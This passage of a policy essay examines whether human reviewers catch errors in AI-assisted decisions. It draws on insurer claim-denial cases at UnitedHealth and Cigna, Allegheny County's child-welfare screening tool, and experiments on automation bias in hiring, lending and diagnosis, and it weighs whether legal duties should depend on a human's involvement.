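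The impact assessment also cites a survey in which 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making, rising to 10% of large firms. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and concludes that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But the ICO's own recruitment findings show that employers used the same label for decisions that nobody meaningfully reviewed, so the 1% figure is probably too low.

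### Nursing-facility denials at UnitedHealth

More figures are available for the United States. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke may need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer decides whether to approve the admission (prior authorization) and later reviews whether the stay should continue. UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, uses a sister company, naviHealth, for much of this work. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, based on similar past patients.

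UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what staff are meant to do. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. Only the company's roughly 122 physician medical directors can deny care. They do so after reviewing the patient's clinical information individually and, according to the company, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for discharge and to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies.

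Even on this account, the software could affect who loses coverage. If the review date is based on the predicted length of stay, a patient with a short prediction will be considered for an end to coverage sooner than a patient with a long one, though a physician may then decide each case independently.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a case in which nH Predict apparently projected that a patient would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. One such match proves little, because an accurate prediction would also match the day a patient was ready to leave.

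A more serious concern is that employees may have had little freedom to disagree with the prediction, although UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide". The health news site STAT reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Coordinators had almost no room for their own judgement if the goal applied to each patient, but they could have balanced longer stays against shorter ones if it applied to an employee's average.

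### What the Senate inquiry found

The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, which includes skilled nursing facilities and some specialised hospitals, rose from 8.7% of requests in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The insurer's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

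UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review during the same years. In April 2021 an internal committee approved a tool that points clinicians to relevant evidence in a patient's file. The committee heard that clinicians still had to verify the evidence, and that the tool had cut six to ten minutes from each review in tests. According to minutes of the same meeting, a second tool, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for manual review, had sped up handling and increased denials in early tests. The explanation in the minutes for the extra denials was that the original review had missed evidence against approval.

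If clinicians deny more requests when they use a tool, the tool has probably influenced them, although they still make every denial. This could be an improvement if they had been overlooking evidence without the tool, but the only support for that explanation is the company's statement that it had validated the result. Clinicians might also save the six to ten minutes either by searching less or by thinking less.

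The Senate figures cannot establish that software caused the overall rise in denials, partly because UnitedHealthcare was also moving work to naviHealth. Managers may also be able to raise denials considerably through training alone. At Humana, another of the three insurers, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of such care. The Senate staff could not determine how much Humana used automation in its denials.

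### Appeals against the denials

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth, which processed half of all the requests, denied 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. For UnitedHealthcare the figure was 99.7%, according to a July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

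Across the 19 insurers, patients appealed about 180 of every 1,000 denials and won about 171 (95%) of those appeals. The main uncertainty is whether the other 820 denials would have been reversed at the same rate. Some appeals may also have succeeded because doctors sent new records, or because the insurer did not think the case worth contesting. But reviewers who usually reached sound conclusions would probably not lose nearly every appeal, and the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care.

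These reversals are not evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the software for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspector general examined. The insurer's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. If nH Predict had been the main cause of the earlier denials, the rate should have fallen once coordinators stopped using it. Other tools may have taken its place, or staff may have kept habits they formed while using it. Still, the simplest reading is that physicians can review requests badly without this software.

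The senators say the earlier inquiry documented ways insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations. They asked UnitedHealthcare how many people review requests for post-acute care, how many of those reviewers are physicians, and how many requests the company has handled each year since 2023. With those numbers, people outside the company could roughly calculate the time available per case, which they currently cannot do.

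### The nH Predict lawsuit

Patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict in a proposed class action. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can use contract law, without needing an AI law, to argue that a person had to decide.

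The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017, before it started using the software for these plans. It does not have to disclose the source code. These priorities seem right, because the code would show how nH Predict makes a prediction but not whether an employee could safely ignore the prediction.

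The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not ruled on whether UnitedHealth used the software to deny care. In May 2026, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which automatically approves claims for certain tests and procedures if they carry the right diagnosis codes. For the rest, Cigna's health plans required a medical director to determine whether the care was medically necessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts a 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. According to company documents cited in that report, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment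 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) adds an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. A director who spent all 160 working hours in a month on 60,000 claims would have less than ten seconds for each, too little time to read a medical file. If the figures are right, they are much stronger evidence of nominal review than anything the ICO collected from employers.

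The records do not show that the denials were wrong. If a plan covers a test only for certain conditions and the claim lists a different one, the insurer may have good reason to refuse payment. But a doctor who opened the file might find that the patient had a qualifying condition and that someone had entered the wrong code. Cigna's doctors could not have found such errors in 1.2 seconds per claim.

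Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one would matter under a law limited to machine learning, such as Virginia's bill, but it matters less here because the patients are relying partly on the plan's promise that a medical director would decide.

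Judge Dale Drozd accepted that argument at an early stage of the case, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that it complied with the plans because its doctors were the ones using the system. Drozd described this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News, and found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language. He dismissed some of the other claims. Judges take the patients' allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

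The evidence may become clearer. Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which lawyers for both sides filed in August, reports that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that several of its witnesses have testified. Both sides proposed October 29, 2026 for the patients' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

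Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Screeners take the calls and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records to estimate a child's risk.

For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some inputs and display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The fault resembled a planted-error test, except that the errors were real and unplanned.

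Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where departing from its recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. They seem to have used the scores selectively, which a useful reviewer has to do.

The screeners had heard or read the allegation, which the model did not have because it relied on administrative records. They could also look at those records directly, so they had a chance of noticing when a score did not fit a family's history. They could do this without knowing that the software was faulty or how it worked, as long as they had formed a detailed enough view of the family to doubt a wrong score.

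*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) gives further evidence of independent judgement. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9 percentage points under the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The smaller gap does not by itself mean that the screeners' decisions were more accurate. In interviews, the screeners described weighing the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

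The evidence from the fault also has limits. Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they still followed some. A corrected score is still only a prediction, so a screener who departed from a wrong score did not necessarily make the right decision about the child.

### What separates Allegheny from the other cases

Caseload is the most obvious difference. Cigna's doctors could not have reviewed files at the reported speed, and employers struggled most to show real review when they had many applications. Allegheny's screeners are also busy, but a telephone call takes time whatever the score is. The public figures do not show how many cases each UnitedHealth physician handles, so the effect of caseload there is unknown.

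Information beyond the score probably matters as much, but access to it is not enough. In the ICO's example of red, amber and green candidates, the manager could open everyone's answers, but he could also finish his work without reading them. A screener taking a report of child abuse, by contrast, has to learn what the caller is alleging. This is another reason to have recruiters read applications before they see the scores.

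Screeners in Allegheny still departed from wrong scores, even though some departures required a supervisor's approval. That is mildly encouraging for organisations that require a second signature. A target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth would discourage disagreement in a different way, because it would count against an employee every time she disagreed, including when she was right. Hiring managers face no such penalty in the ICO's account, but to disagree with a low score they first have to spend time on a candidate whom the software has marked as unpromising.

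The evidence about blame is the thinnest, because none of these records measures what reviewers feared. It is clearer which errors their organisations would notice. The Senate staff found that CVS, the third insurer in their inquiry, used the word "Mistake" for approvals that it thought should have been denials. An insurer learns of a wrongful denial mainly when the patient appeals, which happened in 18% of the nursing-facility cases. An employer almost never finds out that it rejected a good candidate. In child welfare, by contrast, a screener who dismisses a report may later learn that the child came to serious harm. That possibility gives her a strong reason to question a low score, although it could also lead her to recommend unnecessary investigations.

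Allegheny differs from the other cases in several of these conditions and in the kind of work, so field records cannot show which condition matters most.

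## Experiments on whether reviewers correct AI errors

Experiments can isolate the AI's influence better than field records can. Researchers show some participants AI outputs with planted errors or biases, give others the same cases with correct outputs or no AI, and compare their decisions. In most recent experiments, wrong or biased outputs changed reviewers' decisions, but the effect ranged from slight to very large.

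### Recruiters and lenders with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen résumés online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly they favoured one group. Each participant completed one round without AI and three with it. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

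| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Extremely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

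When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias a little, but still followed it about nine times in ten. The recommendations strongly influenced even those participants who rated them as poor.

However, the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never led to an obviously worse choice. A participant could reasonably use the recommendations to break a tie in each round, though doing so over hundreds of decisions would produce discrimination. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers pass on a bias they cannot see in a single case, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a visible mistake.

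Professionals relied on AI much less in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

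About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two steps higher. They followed the discriminatory ("generic") AI as readily as the fair one, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The AI's weak influence still changed who was at a disadvantage. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

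The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap between 90% and 55% with confidence. One likely reason is that the European participants could see differences in age, education and income between the applicants and had opinions about those differences. The American participants saw four similar candidates, so they had little basis for choosing between them except the recommendation.

### Doctors with wrong diagnoses

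Medical experiments can test visible mistakes more directly, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

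Doctors with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average that includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no suggestions.

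Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would discover an AI's error from experience. In one experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless because, under either label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately.

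The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of those labelled "barely sensitive". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Their own choices may have hidden the error, because they treated fewer of the "barely sensitive" patients and so saw fewer of them recover. Recruiters who never interview low-scoring applicants have the same problem.

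Experienced doctors did better in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnosis led by Orson Xu. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often.

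*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience protected radiologists less well. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But the researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

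Reviewers may resist AI errors best when they have their own evidence and know how to use it. The physicians in Xu's study could compare the AI's answer with the picture, while Vinas's doctors had only the AI's label and the results of their own treatments. But the radiologists also had the picture, so access to the evidence is not enough.

### When a person and an AI do better together

A reviewer can be misled by some wrong outputs and still improve the results overall, so researchers also compare a person using AI with the person alone and the AI alone.

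In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested. Participants saw an algorithm's risk score but still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve on the better performer when that was the human and to do worse when it was the AI. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

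One trial from the same period suggests that some doctors lost accuracy by using the AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and others only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

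Some more recent studies found better results. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* found that cardiologists identified most of the fabrications and that combining cardiologists with AMIE led to fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when a cardiologist asked about them. The trial did not directly test AMIE alone, so it cannot show how much the cardiologists added.

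AI also raised clinicians' accuracy by 26 percentage points in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. The clinicians diagnosed each image, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so its main recommendation misled them in at most 13.

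The clinicians rejected this AI's recommendation 104 times and were right in only 33 of those cases, so a high override rate here would have been a bad sign.

### Why reviewers follow wrong outputs

Anchoring means that a person's judgement stays close to the first answer or number she sees. Xu's study gives the most direct evidence of this. Participants who saw the AI's answer before forming their own view deferred to it more. The effect appeared even among physicians and was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first.

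Another possible mechanism is selective acceptance, in which a reviewer follows advice that fits her prejudices and rejects the rest. Green and Chen found that risk scores led participants towards higher predictions for Black defendants and lower predictions for White defendants. The newer evidence is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in their data, personal preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as without one, so participants seem to have kept their preferences and added the AI's influence to them. In the résumé experiment, recommendations that went against racial stereotypes influenced people about as much as those that matched them. Neither participants' stated beliefs nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices.

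These experiments provide little evidence on whether reviewers become inattentive when errors are rare, which is a serious worry for employers with accurate tools. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so they made the AI wrong in three cases out of six or 12 out of 40. A reviewer at work might see one error in a hundred outputs, which gives her less reason to keep looking, and checking everything is unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was a design workshop without a comparison group, so it shows how people approached the task but not how many errors they missed.

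The evidence on time pressure is also indirect. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their results cannot show whether people with more time would have followed the AI less. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still made more errors with flawed suggestions. Over-reliance therefore does not require haste, although haste could make it worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes a journal editorial predicting that the usual time pressures on clinicians will make it worse.

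Reviewers who defer to the AI cannot be identified from their own accounts. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a 2026 pilot with 68 participants, most of them nurses. Participants said they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. An employer that asks its recruiters whether they trust the software will learn little about how they use its scores.

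### Remedies that researchers have tested

Xu's results favour having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output, but the summary gives no figure for the effect on physicians. In the ear study, clinicians made their own diagnosis first and then accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of the cases where the two differed, which shows that people who decide first can still benefit from good advice. All the clinicians decided first, so the study cannot measure how much doing so helped.

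The protection also seems incomplete. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered once, saw a language model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their answers often stayed the same, and some got worse.

**Written reasons.** Some organisations ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for reasons either way would remove that difference. Neither the résumé experiment nor the Commission's study tested this, but the trial in Pakistan is relevant. It scored doctors in both groups on the evidence they gave for and against each possible diagnosis, so they all had to explain their reasoning. Flawed suggestions still lowered scores by 14 points. The scores might have been worse without that requirement, but giving reasons for and against each diagnosis clearly did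 not solve the problem.

**Training.** The 20 hours of training in Pakistan did not solve the problem either. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial could not measure how much it helped, if at all. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations before screening résumés. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. But none of the follow-up comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant, so an employer should not expect much from a short bias exercise.

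**Warnings.** General warnings have had mixed results. The Commission's researchers told participants that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. In that experiment, 175 students classified tissue images after reading that the AI was 20% wrong, that it was 80% correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The two accuracy statements are equivalent, so the experiment tested whether the wording mattered.

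Warnings about individual cases seem more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases, and the suggestions for three of them contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded accuracy rating (green, yellow or red) for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

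This is a useful gain for little extra work, but the trial may overstate what the lights would achieve in practice. The ratings came from three other language models, which could spot the errors fairly easily because the researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's suggestions only. If all the models made the same mistake on their own, perhaps because they had learned from similar data, the light might be green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it is unclear which helped.

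**Explanations.** An explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when the AI's predictions came with explanations, but 20 of them did worse. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers. For members of the public in Xu's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

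So an average gain can hide a loss in the cases that human review is meant to catch. An employer that adds explanations to its scoring software should measure their effect on correct and wrong scores separately.

**Sending only uncertain cases to a person.** This would let reviewers spend more time on fewer files. *Unequal Uncertainty* analyses two ways of treating uncertain predictions: hiding them so that the reviewer decides unaided, or showing them with a yellow flag. Both require a cut-off for uncertainty. The paper measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

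*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the system is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. With a cut-off of 0.9, a lender would treat a prediction as uncertain if the software put the applicant's chance of default between about 32% and 68%.

Relying on a system's uncertainty misses errors the system is confident about. If the software gives a reliable borrower a 95% chance of default, her case gets no special attention. Uncertainty is also often higher for groups with little data in the system, so hiding uncertain predictions would give those applicants a different and often slower process. The paper prefers flags on legal grounds but leaves open whether they improve decisions. The traffic-light trial is some evidence that flags can help, although its lights came from other models rather than the system's own uncertainty.

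### How far the results apply to working reviewers

Most of these tasks were short and artificial. Wilson and colleagues paid participants $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices. The Commission's study used professionals, but their task was to choose people to do arithmetic. In follow-up discussions, participants saw some resemblance to their own work but questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice.

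Real reviewers could do better than these participants. They may know their subject and organisation well and have information the AI lacks, as Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners did. Working recruiters may also reduce some biases. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared gender bias on a real recruitment platform when recruiters searched for candidates themselves, when AI matched candidates to jobs, and when the two worked together. It presents human oversight as important for reducing bias. This conflicts with the résumé experiment, though platform records cannot hold the candidates constant as an experiment can.

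There are also reasons to expect worse results at work. A recruiter might get bored after seeing thousands of recommendations, but a participant who sees three has no time to. Errors are usually rarer at work, managers may set targets for speed, and an employee may have to justify disagreeing with the AI to her supervisor. Laboratory participants also have no employer to please, whereas the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. These professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

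The effect sizes in these experiments therefore poorly predict what will happen in any particular workplace. A 14-point loss among 44 doctors does not mean that a bank's loan officers will lose 14 points, or any at all. The experiments are more useful for ruling out assumptions, such as the idea that trained professionals will notice a wrong output because they are free to reject it. An employer that relies on that assumption would need to test it by planting errors in its own reviewers' ordinary work.

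## Whether legal duties should depend on a human's involvement

Some reviewers catch AI errors and others repeat them, so a law that exempts every reviewed decision will also exempt decisions in which the review achieved nothing. Legislators might still accept this, because a law that covers every decision in which AI plays a part also has drawbacks.

### Arguments for a narrow threshold

The main argument for a narrow threshold is that it puts duties where people most need them. If software refuses a loan and no employee sees the file, nobody at the bank can notice that the software confused the applicant with someone else, but a loan officer who reads the file might. Notices, assessments and appeals partly make up for a missing reviewer, so they may seem wasteful when an employee does review the decision.

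Making legal duties depend on a human's involvement is reasonable if the officer reviewing an application checks the file properly. But even a good reviewer can't tell from single files that the software scores one group of applicants too low. An impact assessment or a bias audit can find that kind of fault.

A narrow threshold also gives companies a reason to keep people in charge. A lender that faced the same duties with or without loan officers would save nothing on compliance by keeping them. However, the lender has an incentive to employ the cheapest reviewer who satisfies the law, and that reviewer's skill may also decline. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the competence they need to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. An officer who has spent five years confirming scores may no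 longer be good at assessing a borrower without a score.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs, but small ones may give up AI tools or leave the state. He wants Colorado to exclude general-purpose tools that summarise, translate or draft if a person "retains full decision authority". This test would exempt these tools even if the person never used that authority. The concern about small firms is fair, but the cost depends on the duties as well as the threshold. A small landlord can add a sentence about AI to a standard letter for almost nothing, whereas an impact assessment could cost more than the software. Legislators can therefore require such notices broadly and limit impact assessments to a narrower set of uses.

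Discrimination law already applies to lenders, landlords and employers whether a person or software decides. In lending, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act also require notices after adverse decisions. Crenshaw asks Colorado to treat those notices as compliance with its own rules. This makes sense for credit, where a second letter with the same reasons would add little. The argument is weaker for hiring, because US employers often don't have to give rejected applicants reasons. And if software rejects an applicant because it misread her employment dates, discrimination law doesn't help her unless the mistake is connected to a characteristic such as race or sex.

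### Arguments against it

The most familiar objection to making legal duties depend on a human's involvement is that organizations could avoid those duties just by having someone sign off on automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that 20 restricted only "solely" automated decisions. He argues that nominal human involvement is enough to escape such rules as written. The rules also miss many of the systems that cause public outcry, because in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already.

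Defenders of narrow thresholds can reply that a good definition solves this problem. None of the policies in Green's survey defined "meaningful" oversight precisely, but California's privacy rules now list what a reviewer must know and do. That definition makes it riskier for a company to rely on a reviewer who merely signs off, though the company is still the first to judge whether its own review meets the definition.

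The loss of notice seems a more serious objection, because it applies even when the review is good. *Humanwashing* says people could easily know "not much" about decisions that fall outside the GDPR's protections because a human took part. Suppose a loan applicant's credit score includes a debt owed by someone else with the same name. A careful loan officer may have no way to notice, but the applicant would recognise the mistake at once if the bank told her about the debt. If the officer's involvement removes the bank's duty to tell her, the law excludes the person most likely to find the error.

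A further problem with thresholds that depend on influence is that denying a tool's influence can undermine the reason for using it. Green identifies this problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 criminal case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that cannot change any is not worth using. An employer that claims its hiring scores make no difference faces a similar objection, since it presumably bought the software to make better choices. It could answer that the software only saves time, which is plausible for a tool that finds relevant passages in an application but less so for one that ranks applicants.

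### Blame for the reviewer

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed when an automated system fails, even if she controlled it only nominally and had limited power to prevent the failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Another example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety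 driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's original automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

Green gives an example closer to decisions about individuals. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to use the system.

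Under a narrow threshold, a benefits caseworker's approval can take her agency's software outside the law and leave her to be blamed for its errors. If the agency gives her 200 recommendations a day, she cannot review them carefully, but her superiors can still say that she was free to disagree.

Elish's account of moral crumple zones covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The manufacturer took the blame, partly because the facts emerged slowly and the technicians could not have known about the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mostly after highly publicised accidents. A wrong rejection for a job rarely attracts publicity, so many reviewers will escape blame because nobody discovers the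 mistake. Reviewers in child welfare or policing are at greater risk of becoming moral crumple zones, because one bad decision there can become national news.

### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

A better reviewer would not always help, though all of these arguments assume so. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a human tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the human. Green explains that reviewing is hard because organisations usually adopt software that outperforms their staff in some respect, for that reason, and then ask the same staff to check it. He also cites evidence that US judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increases detention, and that they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

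A more accurate AI leaves a reviewer fewer mistakes to correct, so a law that rewards a lender for adding human judgement could make lending decisions more expensive and less accurate. Green is a critic of government algorithms but accepts that agencies should rely mainly on software if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

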